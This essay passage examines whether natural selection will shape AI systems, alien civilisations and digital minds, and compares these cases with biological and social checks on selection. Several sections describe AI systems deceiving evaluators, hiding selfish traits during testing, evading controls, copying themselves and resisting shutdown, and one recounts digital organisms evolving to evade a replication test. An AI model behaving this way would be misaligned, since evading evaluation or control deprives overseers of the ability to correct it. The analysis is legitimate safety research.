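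Sandberg suggests a different defence, in which a civilisation that could turn matter into energy threatens to destroy its own resources before an invader can seize them. The invader would then be worse off than if it had stayed at home. He notes that this deters only invaders who want the resources. It would be a poor threat against an agent that is happy to see galaxies destroyed, no matter who destroys them. A defender may also find it hard to make the threat credible if the territory is full of people it cares about.

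There is also a broader dispute about whether spreading through space would make humanity safer at all. Phil Torres, drawing on evolutionary biology and theories of international relations, argues in Nautilus that colonising the universe could raise the risk of annihilation. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls his argument largely flawed but accepts that plans for space should take the risk of vast suffering seriously. The disagreement partly depends on the same unknown, since distant neighbours are much less dangerous if attacking across that distance takes a lot of resources.

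### Would other civilisations be competitors?

A civilisation that had stopped competition at home might still meet others that hadn't. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" aliens, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and keep expanding until they meet one another.

Hanson and colleagues try to explain why humans appeared so early. Suppose advanced life requires *n* hard steps, each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time *T* is then proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that is habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear long after us. Hanson and colleagues propose that we are early because grabby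 aliens will soon fill the universe, and no new civilisation like ours can begin inside their territory. They estimate that such aliens already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. The aliens must also expand very fast, since we would probably see slow ones in our sky.

Every civilisation in the model expands at the same speed, so the model doesn't show that selection among civilisations favours speed. A simple calculation suggests the effect could be small. If all civilisations start at the same time, one that is 1% slower than the rivals surrounding it loses only around 2% of its territory, because it still reaches the nearby stars first. When two fleets leave the same planet, however, a 1% difference in speed can decide which gets almost everything.

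*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay by Jim Buhler, also separates selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. Buhler considers it trivially true that, other things equal, values that encourage expansion will control more territory, but he is uncertain how strong the effect is. He expects selection within civilisations to matter far more unless their values become locked in early. One commenter thinks even selection within civilisations is fairly weak, because the people now seeking control of advanced AI seem only somewhat more grabby than average, though this evidence comes from a single civilisation that hasn't begun to settle space. Another commenter observes that if the best engines bring everyone close to light speed, slightly grabby and extremely grabby civilisations will spread at about the same rate.

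Scruples could still slow a civilisation considerably. In another comment on the essay, a reader imagines that the only route to mature technology involves creating minds that suffer. Civilisations that refused to take that route would fall far behind. If several routes led to the same technology, they could choose a different one and lose much less ground.

All of this assumes that other civilisations are near enough to meet. The astronomer David Kipping notes that the idea of hard steps has attracted forceful criticism, and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) offers a simpler model without it. Self-spreading technology that moves at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched it. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Nothing has reached us, but observers like us could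 exist only in the regions that remain empty. Kipping therefore argues that how rare we should infer such launches to be depends on disputed rules for reasoning about our own existence. One rule, which favours hypotheses with more observers, gives the most weight to a universe that is about 63% full.

Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that grabby civilisations visibly change their surroundings. If they don't, an ordinary-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding towards us.

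Carlsmith thinks the most natural explanation for the silence is that life is extremely rare and the universe is very big, so there may well be no one within reach. He finds the reasoning behind the grabby aliens model too elaborate to outweigh this, though he admits he could be wrong. If fully grown locusts arrived from elsewhere, he accepts that a civilisation that had restrained its growth would probably lose to them or have to join a wasteful arms race. If nobody is within reach, the only competitors we need to worry about are our own descendants.

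## Are AI systems and other digital minds subject to natural selection?

Our descendants might be software. Much of the literature on selection and the long-term future is about digital minds because they could reproduce in ways that no animal can. Copying a program takes little time and produces an exact match, so the copy has all the original's skills from the start and needs no childhood. Engineers, or the program itself, can also edit a design directly instead of waiting for a useful mutation.

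Selection acts over generations. A program that copied itself once a day would go through a thousand generations in under three years, while humans would take about 25,000 years. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects even shorter generations. He imagines AI systems that modify their own code thousands of times an hour and go through millions or billions of generations within a human lifetime.

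This comparison can mislead because a new generation matters to selection only if its members differ and the differences have time to affect their success. Selection cannot favor one exact copy over another until something changes the design. If a company needs six months to find out whether customers prefer its new model, a thousand rounds of selection take 500 years, however quickly the company can copy the files.

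### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues from two premises:

1. AI development meets the conditions for natural selection, and competition may make selection a dominant force in it.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
3. Therefore the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The first premise sets out the usual conditions of variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. AI systems will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Developers customise old systems, imitate their competitors' products, and reuse data and architectures even when they train a new system from scratch, so traits can be inherited without a program reproducing itself. Systems spread at different rates because people adopt those that are useful or merely seem useful.

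For the second premise, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so he expects it to do better on the whole. Companies that use such agents gain an advantage over their competitors, who then copy them. People also check the agents' work less and less, because checking costs money and the agents usually get things right.

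Evolution sometimes produces altruism, mainly towards relatives and others who can return a favour. Hendrycks doubts that either kind of altruism would protect us from AI systems that surpass us at everything, because they wouldn't be our kin and would eventually have little need of our help. Even if some developers built altruistic systems, he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them, though he allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

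Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent to spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. A spreadsheet that replaces a clerk would also count as selfish under this definition. Selection for selfishness in this sense might produce nothing worse than unemployment, so he also needs the stronger claim that the AIs favoured by selection would deceive people and seek power over them.

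In "AI Survival Stories", Cappelen and colleagues give four reasons to doubt that extremely powerful AI systems would have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, one of which is selection pressure. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that none of the four is a significant challenge. In reply to the claim that AI systems will come into conflict with people, he points out that nation-states also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and get into conflicts. To conclude that they will destroy humanity, we would need to know how the conflict leads to destruction.

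The same question applies to the argument from selection, since knowing that a trait spreads doesn't tell us how far agents with that trait would go. However, Cappelen and colleagues count the loss of human autonomy as a form of destruction, and Hendrycks describes how that could happen as competing companies hand over one decision after another to AI systems. His account explains a loss of control much better than extinction.

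### Are AI systems more like dogs than wolves?

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the conditions for natural selection are so easy to meet that we can infer little from them about whether a system is selfish. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in design have only small effects on fitness, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Most computer viruses, for example, are a marginal case because they copy themselves but don't vary.

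Boudry and Friederich think AI development may be a marginal case of natural selection too. It isn't clear whether its variation would come from copying errors, deliberate experiments or complete redesigns. AI developers also borrow from one another, while animals inherit nearly everything from their parents. If every company adopts a good idea in the same month, the idea spreads without any company outcompeting the others. In the Price equation, this change appears in the transmission term, and the selection term is zero.

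Boudry and Friederich consider how far intelligent agents direct the process to be the most important dimension. Engineers can plan which variants to make and choose which to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think the choosing matters more. Even if every variant arose at random, the people choosing among them would determine which traits spread.

They therefore compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others, so breeding meets all the conditions for selection. Yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and when a dog attacks humans, people often kill it or prevent it from reproducing.

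Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection can occur either way, but they think the distinction is crucial to what it favours. They accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. Their objection seems right, so Hendrycks needs a separate argument that human choices won't control the outcome.

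Boudry and Friederich define domestication by human control over reproduction, the usual but disputed criterion. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species emerged from a greater variety of interactions than this criterion covers, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. The dispute hardly affects the argument about AI, which depends on who controls copying, not on whether we call it domestication. Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

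Breeding also works only if the breeder can recognise the unwanted trait. If selfish designs would otherwise leave 10% more copies than the rest, developers would have to detect and discard more than about 9% of them in each generation to stop them from spreading. Detecting them would be harder than identifying a dog that bites if they behaved well whenever someone was testing them.

Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems that understand how people are testing them and hide their selfishness. They answer that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument risks being circular. They add that a Darwinian process would require many generations of systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever noticing the trait and selecting against it.

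The first answer is insufficient because developers keep designs that pass their tests. A design that happens to behave well only during tests can therefore survive without wanting to, just as a warbler can raise offspring without wanting descendants. The second answer is stronger, but it depends on developers noticing the trait while it is still weak enough to remove.

### Would competition between companies undo the breeding?

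No single actor controls a market the way a breeder controls which animals reproduce, so companies might together produce AI systems that none of them wanted. Hendrycks sees signs that companies are already putting other goals ahead of safety, such as the move from relatively transparent programs to deep learning systems whose abilities developers can barely predict.

Boudry and Friederich respond by citing the history of two other risky technologies, aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and accidents are expensive. The security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Some early critics of nuclear energy predicted that competition would make it less safe, but it now causes very few deaths per unit of energy compared with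 other sources.

They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor, so it can fail in many more ways, and that its developers understand it less well. But they argue that a wide range of uses will also bring a wide range of tests, and that people bred plants and animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Breeders did sometimes get nasty surprises, such as poisonous potatoes.

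These examples show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a plane crash is sudden, public and easy to trace to an airline. Customers can't punish a company for harm they don't notice, and they may not want to if the harm falls on somebody else.

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's worry would apply if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision. If such systems also varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection could produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. This might start by mistake, or because a rogue actor deliberately set up a contest for survival.

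Even feral systems might not evolve blindly, since intelligent agents could plan their own successors. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligence would submit to a process as bumbling as natural selection. They speculate that natural selection is becoming less important on Earth as intelligence grows. Humans, for example, already partly control the evolution of their livestock.

But planning doesn't necessarily end selection, because an agent can control its own successors without controlling its rivals. The colonists in Hanson's model plan every launch, but the race still determines whose descendants are at the front. To end the competition, someone would have to control all the competitors, or the competitors would have to reach an agreement and keep it. Greater intelligence might make either outcome easier to achieve, but wouldn't guarantee it.

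### What a formal model shows

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why Hendrycks draws such an extreme conclusion without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. He wants a model that accounts for two things. First, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and most people don't look for ruthless assistants. Second, people can use contracts to reward an AI for doing what they want, as they do with human employees. An AI might still shirk, but people would stop investing in it if it did no useful work.

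Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design their own successors. A program's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its successors. A successor may have little in common with its parent, and the process never returns to an earlier program, so Harris represents it as a branching tree instead of a series of small, reversible mutations.

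In this model, a program's own fitness matters less than that of its descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After ten generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 3 and B's by a factor of about 58. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the *lineage exponent*. It is 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so B's line takes over. Selection therefore favors programs that are good at designing successors that also reproduce successfully.

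Fitness doesn't have to rise in the model, since programs could keep designing worse successors. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

The second assumption is stronger than it may look. Suppose a program has a fitness of 2 and a tenth of its successors are exact copies. If only a tenth of the copies' successors are also exact copies, the number of copies is multiplied by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 each generation, so it shrinks. But if the first copies reliably copy themselves, the number starts small and doubles every generation. Software that can preserve a successful design exactly therefore brings us closer to the conditions in which selection maximises fitness.

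Harris also considers a case in which programs gain fitness both by being useful and by deceiving the people who evaluate them, and shows that evolution then selects for both qualities. For example, a program that scores 5 for usefulness and 2 for deception beats one that scores 6 for usefulness and 0 for deception. So Cowen is probably right that AI systems will evolve to please us at first, but the systems that please us may not serve us best.

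Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This should reduce the reward for deception, though a program that excels at the task might still do harm elsewhere. In his model, catastrophes can occur even when fitness reaches its maximum if there is no limit on how harmful a program can be. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and assumes that people keep control of computing power, which they would lose if the systems went feral.

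### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on *evolvable AI*, meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. Boudry welcomes the distinction as similar to his own in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), but argues that we are further from the dangerous scenario than Müller, Szathmáry and Steels suggest.

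Most existing examples involve artificial selection, in which developers choose the tests and can stop the process whenever they like. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt create variants of the instructions that people give to a language model and keep those that score well. AutoML-Zero does much the same with simple machine-learning programs.

Users select software too. Hendrycks describes how Chrome spread because people preferred it, while Microsoft retired Internet Explorer and built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Cowen cites people's preference for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. In all these cases, a design spreads because it gives someone what they want, so the cases are poor evidence about which traits would spread among programs that controlled their own copying.

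The boundary between the two scenarios may not be sharp. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, discuss a system called Continual Harness, in which an AI agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory as it runs. This provides variation that lasts, though within one agent and not yet in a competing population. Rana and Singh propose checking AI systems for five properties:

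- They can create new instances of themselves without human help.
- Changes to their instructions, memory or code persist in later versions.
- They have some way of producing variants, such as rewriting their own code.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, sales or success in evading controls.
- They have access to outside resources, such as cloud computing or robots.

This makes the dispute more precise by replacing a general question about whether AI evolves with questions that can be answered for each system. A chatbot that a company updates twice a year may have the second and fourth properties but lack the first. Rana and Singh want developers to record each system's ancestry and observe firm limits, such as never letting a system acquire cloud computing for itself. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* lists similar proposals from Müller and his co-authors, including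 controlling replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and so may miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, developers would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure in 100,000 tests, but a billion uses would lead to about a thousand failures. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the research took place, adds that, in contrast to animal breeding, developers will probably select AI systems for greater cognitive capacity, which may make them harder to control.

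Müller and colleagues also point out that some AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. This ability did not evolve, but it could allow evolution to begin. They believe the possible collapse of society justifies regulation now, even though experts disagree about how close the danger is. This may be sensible policy, but it doesn't settle the disagreement with Boudry over timing, since one can prepare for a disaster without thinking it is near.

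### Shulman's superorganisms

Selection could favour groups as well as individual programs or designs. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that it would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

The main advantage of emulation superorganisms is that they can delete copies freely, because their members would accept deletion. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would rather escape. People are rarely at their most productive, because they get tired, bored and distracted. An emulation could save its state when it was fresh, and for each short task the superorganism could start a copy from that state, let it do the work and then delete it. If an ordinary emulation averages half its peak output, this doubles the work done on the same computer. Shulman thinks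 the gain could be severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

A superorganism could keep improving over time by training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, or trying out changes to their software, then keeping the best results and deleting the rest. Many of the experiments would leave copies mentally ill or impaired, which would be horrifying if emulations are conscious.

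Shulman expects competition to turn these advantages into dominance. Once emulations are cheap, owners keep making more until an emulation's wages just cover the cost of running it. If the members of a superorganism do twice as much work for the same running costs, and pay per task falls until they just break even, ordinary emulations earn only half their running costs. A country could ban superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, it would soon fall behind countries that allowed them.

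The argument requires people who would agree to this treatment of their copies. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He notes that the question concerned a person's successor, whereas a member of a superorganism would often die while other copies of the same original lived on. But some people would also die for a cause, as soldiers do. A few volunteers might be enough for the market, since one suitable person could supply billions of copies.

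Such volunteers could make superorganisms dangerous in war. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Self-interested individuals would regard this as a disaster, but a superorganism might treat it as routine because it could replace the lost members with copies as soon as it had rebuilt the hardware.

A superorganism could also keep its values stable more easily than a family or a company. All copies of a saved state start with the same motives, so the group could test these thoroughly once and then delete each copy before experience changed its motives. The probability *p* that a successor keeps its maker's values, from the earlier formula *p* × *F*, would then be close to 1. That would remove much of the disadvantage of caring what one's successors value.

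A superorganism also wouldn't have to copy itself as much as possible. If it had developed a better kind of worker, it could limit the number of copies to keep their wages high and spend the profits on research or on its other aims. Self-interested copies would find it much harder to limit their numbers without a law against unlicensed copying. Selection might therefore favour groups whose members do not replicate whenever they can. The members' lives could still be as bleak as those in Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario. For example, a copy of someone who loves music might exist only for an hour's work and never have time to listen to any.

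Competition between superorganisms could still change their values. Shulman expects each to face pressure to try risky alterations, because a small gain in productivity would let it expand enormously and falling behind could push it below subsistence. He thinks they would probably try to escape this pressure by forming a singleton, and that mutual inspection by trusted copies would make this easier. This would lower the risk of endless competition but raise the risk of a permanent singleton with bad values.

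*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg's proposal that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", much as two kinds of microbe once fused to form complex cells. This is speculative, but if it happened, selection would act on humans and AI together, and AI systems that harmed their human partners might reduce their own fitness.

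## Has a larger whole ever suppressed selection among its parts?

Fusions like the one that produced complex cells are the best evidence that free competition among replicators can end. A human body has around 30 trillion cells, all descended from organisms that lived alone, and nearly all now divide only when the body needs them to. Genes, insects and fishing villages offer other examples, which differ in how the whole restrains its parts and how often that restraint fails.

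### Selection within groups and between them

Selection can act on two levels at once. Within a group, the type that replicates fastest gains share. But if groups with many cooperators outgrow the others, cooperators can still gain share in the population as a whole.

In a simple model, two groups have 100 members each. Every member leaves one copy of itself, plus extra copies equal to twice the fraction of its group that cooperates, but cooperating reduces a member's total by 0.2. In group A, where 80% cooperate, free riders leave 2.6 copies each and cooperators leave 2.4. In group B, where 20% cooperate, free riders leave 1.4 and cooperators leave 1.2.

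| | Cooperators | Free riders | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 → 192 | 20 → 52 | 80% → 79% |
| Group B | 20 → 24 | 80 → 112 | 20% → 18% |
| Both | 100 → 216 | 100 → 164 | 50% → 57% |

The cooperators' share falls in both groups but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators grows faster. The Price equation, applied to groups, separates the two effects. Differences between the groups add 8.5 percentage points to the cooperators' overall share, and selection within the groups subtracts 1.7.

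This doesn't last on its own. If the groups stay apart, free riders keep gaining in both until hardly any cooperators are left. If everyone mixes and forms two new groups with 57% cooperators in each, selection has no difference between groups to act on, and the cooperators' share falls to 54% in the next generation. Cooperators therefore need groups that keep differing, or something that removes the free riders' advantage inside the group. A fine of 0.2 copies for free riding would be enough here.

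Poultry breeding provides a test of selection between groups. Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes fatally, and a breeder who picks the best individual layers may be picking hens that injure their cage-mates. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each cage as a whole. Between the second generation and the sixth, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as among unselected hens living alone (9.1%). Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since survival doubled while the daily rate of laying rose by less than a third.

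Most of the change came by the third generation, a speed that surprised Muir. Housing relatives together probably helped. Choosing a cage meant choosing a family, so the differences between cages were more heritable than they would have been if cage-mates were unrelated.

### Major transitions

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described how separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. They noted that after many such transitions, things that used to replicate independently could replicate only as parts of something larger.

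When parts combine into a larger whole, the whole is vulnerable to any part that multiplies at its expense. Such transitions therefore require mechanisms that moderate conflict within the group, as *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* points out. The known mechanisms weaken one of the three conditions for selection: variation among the parts, inheritance of that variation, and its effect on reproduction.

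### Genes that break the rules of inheritance

Animals carry two copies of most genes but put only one into each sperm or egg. Meiosis, the cell division that makes sperm and eggs, normally gives each copy an equal chance of being included. A gene then has to spread by helping the animal leave more offspring, because it can't gain an advantage over the other copy inside the same animal.

Some genes, called *meiotic drivers*, get around this. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* describes them in insects, fungi, plants and mammals. One of the best studied is Segregation Distorter, a set of linked genes in fruit flies that kills sperm carrying the rival chromosome. A male with one copy can pass it to all his offspring instead of half, yet its frequency remains below 10% in every wild population.

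In the preprint *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in 90 strains of flies from North Carolina. Only two strains seemed to lack the DNA sequence that the driver targets. Of the other 88, 74 carried something that weakened the driver, mostly suppressor genes elsewhere in the genome.

Suppressors can spread because males have fewer offspring when the driver kills their sperm. In the laboratory, males with the driver and one strong suppressor had 225 offspring on average, against 104 for males with the driver alone. By that count, the driver gained nothing from killing sperm, since it would reach more offspring by passing to half of 225 than to all of 104. These males had two mates each, however, and the loss of sperm may matter less in the wild.

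Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, model a more general version of this conflict. A gene distorts some trait of the animal, such as the sex ratio of its offspring, in a way that spreads the gene but harms the animal. Nearly all the other genes lose by this, so selection favours any of them that suppresses the distorter cheaply enough. In the simplest model, a suppressor spreads if

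*c*(suppression) < *c*(distortion),

where each *c* is the fraction of its offspring that the animal loses. If suppression costs 2%, a distorter that costs 1% will survive, while one that costs 10% will provoke a suppressor and disappear. Selection also tends to make distorters stronger, which pushes them over the threshold.

In this model, a large majority of genes restrains a small minority without any central authority. The fruit flies do not test the model directly. Scott and West exclude Segregation Distorter because it gains by killing sperm rather than by changing a trait. Suppression also does not always succeed. *Ancient gene drives* discusses drivers that have remained stable in natural populations, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years.

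### Cancer

Cancer is selection among the cells of one body. A mutation lets a cell divide when it shouldn't, its descendants inherit the mutation, and those that divide fastest or evade the body's defences take over the tumour.

The body limits this in several ways. It grows from a single fertilised egg, so its cells begin with almost no genetic differences for selection to act on. Shulman's superorganisms would have the same advantage, because their members would be copied from one saved state. The body's cells also repair damaged DNA, and many destroy themselves if the damage is too great. Chromosome tips shorten at each division, which eventually stops most cell lines, and immune cells kill some of the abnormal cells that remain. Sperm and eggs come from a separate line of cells, so a tumour's cells normally leave no descendants after the host dies. There are a few exceptions, such as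 a contagious tumour that arose in a dog thousands of years ago and still spreads between dogs when they mate.

These defences are impressive given how many cells each person has, but they still fail the whole person fairly often. The World Health Organization's cancer agency estimated in 2024 that about one person in five develops cancer, and that about one man in nine and one woman in twelve dies of it.

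Cancer is most common where selection among bodies is weak. Most cancers appear in later life, when people have usually finished having children and better defences would hardly increase the number of their descendants. Elephants have many more cells than humans and live for decades, but don't seem to get more cancer. They have about 20 versions of TP53, a gene that helps to stop damaged cells dividing, while humans have one. Biologists are still working out how much the extra versions contribute.

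### Worker policing

In ants, bees and wasps, unfertilised eggs become males, so workers in many species can produce males even though they can't mate. If they all did so, fewer workers would do anything else for the colony. In some species, workers eat one another's eggs or attack workers whose ovaries are developing. Biologists call this *worker policing*.

The traditional explanation relies on kinship. A worker's brother carries copies of a quarter of her genes. If the queen mated only once, the son of another worker carries three eighths, so on kinship alone workers should prefer their nephews to their brothers. But if the queen mated with *n* males who fathered equal numbers of workers, the average for other workers' sons is

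1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

A honeybee worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is also 0.25 if the queen mated with two males, but only 0.15 if the queen mated with ten. Honeybee queens mate with ten or more males, so workers pass on more of their genes by removing each other's eggs and raising the queen's sons.

This can't be the whole explanation, because policing also occurs where kinship predicts the opposite. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) emphasises colony efficiency. According to *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera*, a mutation for policing can take over if it raises the colony's reproductive efficiency enough.

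These explanations are hard to tell apart in one Florida ant. In *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, workers left worker-laid eggs alone in young colonies and destroyed them only once colonies were large, although relatedness hadn't changed. But *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* questions whether this is policing, because workers of this species are very unlikely to lay eggs while a fertile queen is present and take about 60 days to start without one. They may destroy any egg that seems unfamiliar. Such a rule could limit worker reproduction without being an adaptation for that purpose, like the warbler's rule about gaping chicks.

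Some colonies manage with much less restraint. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that most males in this species are the sons of workers. A whole can therefore survive much competition among its parts, at least if the colony lasts only a season.

### An attempt to ban fast replicators

All these restraints evolved. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to impose one on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. He wanted to study how they cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent any mutation that made them replicate faster.

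Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs while still replicating quickly outside the test.

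He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication, but only some of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Each mutation was tested only once, while the faster replication continued afterwards. A lineage that lost half its members once and then grew 10% faster per generation than its rivals would make up the loss in eight generations.

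Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This measured replication in the organisms' actual environment, so passing an artificial test no longer helped them.

This anecdote comes from a collection of surprises, so we can't infer from it how often such evasion occurs. It does show that evasion doesn't require intelligence or intent. Ofria could inspect every organism and delete it at will, which is about as good a position as an enforcer can hope for, and he still needed three attempts.

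### Two fishing villages

People can see that competition is harming them and agree to limit it. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied communities sharing a resource that anyone could overuse. She objected to the assumption that only private ownership or a central authority can save such a resource.

One of her examples is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers had come into violent conflict over the best spots by the early 1970s. They spent more than a decade working out a solution. Each September, they list the eligible fishers and the named fishing sites, which are far enough apart that nets don't block one another. They then draw lots for the sites. Until January everyone moves one site east each day, and after that one site west, because the fish reverse their migration. This gives everyone a turn at the best sites.

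Monitoring takes almost no effort. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site arrives early and will notice an intruder, and the others support him because they want their own turns protected. The few violations were easy to settle in the coffeehouse. The SES Library case record *Alanya Coastal Fishery* adds that the agreement isn't legally binding and that violators face social sanctions, exclusion from later lotteries and sometimes threats of violence. In 1983 there were 37 boats for 34 sites, so a few boats always had to wait their turn.

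The lottery alone probably wouldn't be enough. Kaivanto (2018) argues that when catches differ greatly between sites, allocation by lottery isn't self-enforcing without additional features. Alanya's daily rotation may be one such feature, since anyone who has a poor site will soon get a better one.

Ostrom also explains why an outside authority might do worse. In her model, two herders share a meadow. Each earns 10 if both show restraint and nothing if both overgraze, while a herder who overgrazes alone earns 11. An authority fines overgrazers 2, but it correctly judges who has overgrazed only 70% of the time. If the other herder shows restraint, showing restraint earns 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4 on average, while overgrazing earns 11 − 0.7 × 2 = 9.6. Both therefore overgraze and end up with −1.4 each, less than the 0 they would earn without an authority. A fine of 2 deters overgrazing only if the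 authority is right more than 75% of the time.

The Sri Lankan village of Mawelle had equally ingenious rules but couldn't limit the number of participants. Its fishers used nets half a mile long and took turns in a sequence so well accepted that an anthropologist who lived there for two years never saw a dispute over it. The beach could make good use of 20 to 30 nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets one share brought in 1/160 of the catch. Two sons who inherited a share would get 1/320 each. If one of them helped build another net, each could have a full share, worth 1/168.

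The extra net added few fish to the total and mostly took from everyone else's catch, but it made sense for the family. The number of nets rose from 32 in 1933 to 71 in 1945 and 108 in 1966, and by 1971 the average net went into the water only seven times a year. Most fishers understood what was happening. A law had limited the nets since 1933, but officials didn't enforce it, and in the 1960s politicians helped two local factions register 24 more. The other fishers at first kept the new nets out by restarting the sequence of turns before it reached them. When they tried this again in 1966, there was a fight at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turn.

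Ostrom attributes the failure to the villagers' lack of power to make and enforce new rules. Mawelle had settled who fishes when, but it had not solved the problem of multiplication, which is what matters for the argument from selection. Neither village shows people overriding selection on inherited values, though, because the fishers were responding to incentives, and those at Alanya wanted a way out of the competition.

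### A whole with no rivals

Competition among wholes shaped the biological restraints on selection among parts. A suppressor of Segregation Distorter spreads because flies that carry it leave more offspring than flies without it. Bodies with poor defences against cancer left fewer descendants, and colonies that wasted effort on internal conflict lost ground to colonies that didn't. Muir could reject a cage of violent hens because he had other cages. Bodies and colonies also kept competing with one another, so selection continued among wholes even when it was suppressed among their parts.

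A world government, which Assadi considers as one way to stop competition between states, would have no such rivals, so it would lack the process that produced and maintained the restraints in living things. It would also have no replacement if it failed. A species can survive if a fifth of its members get cancer, because the rest carry on. A single world institution with a one in five chance of a similar failure would have the same chance of leaving no working institution at all.

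In a footnote, Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem of competition will return whenever civilisations from different planets meet, which might happen much later. But selection would be very weak among a few civilisations that seldom meet, and with so few, luck could easily outweigh good internal rules.

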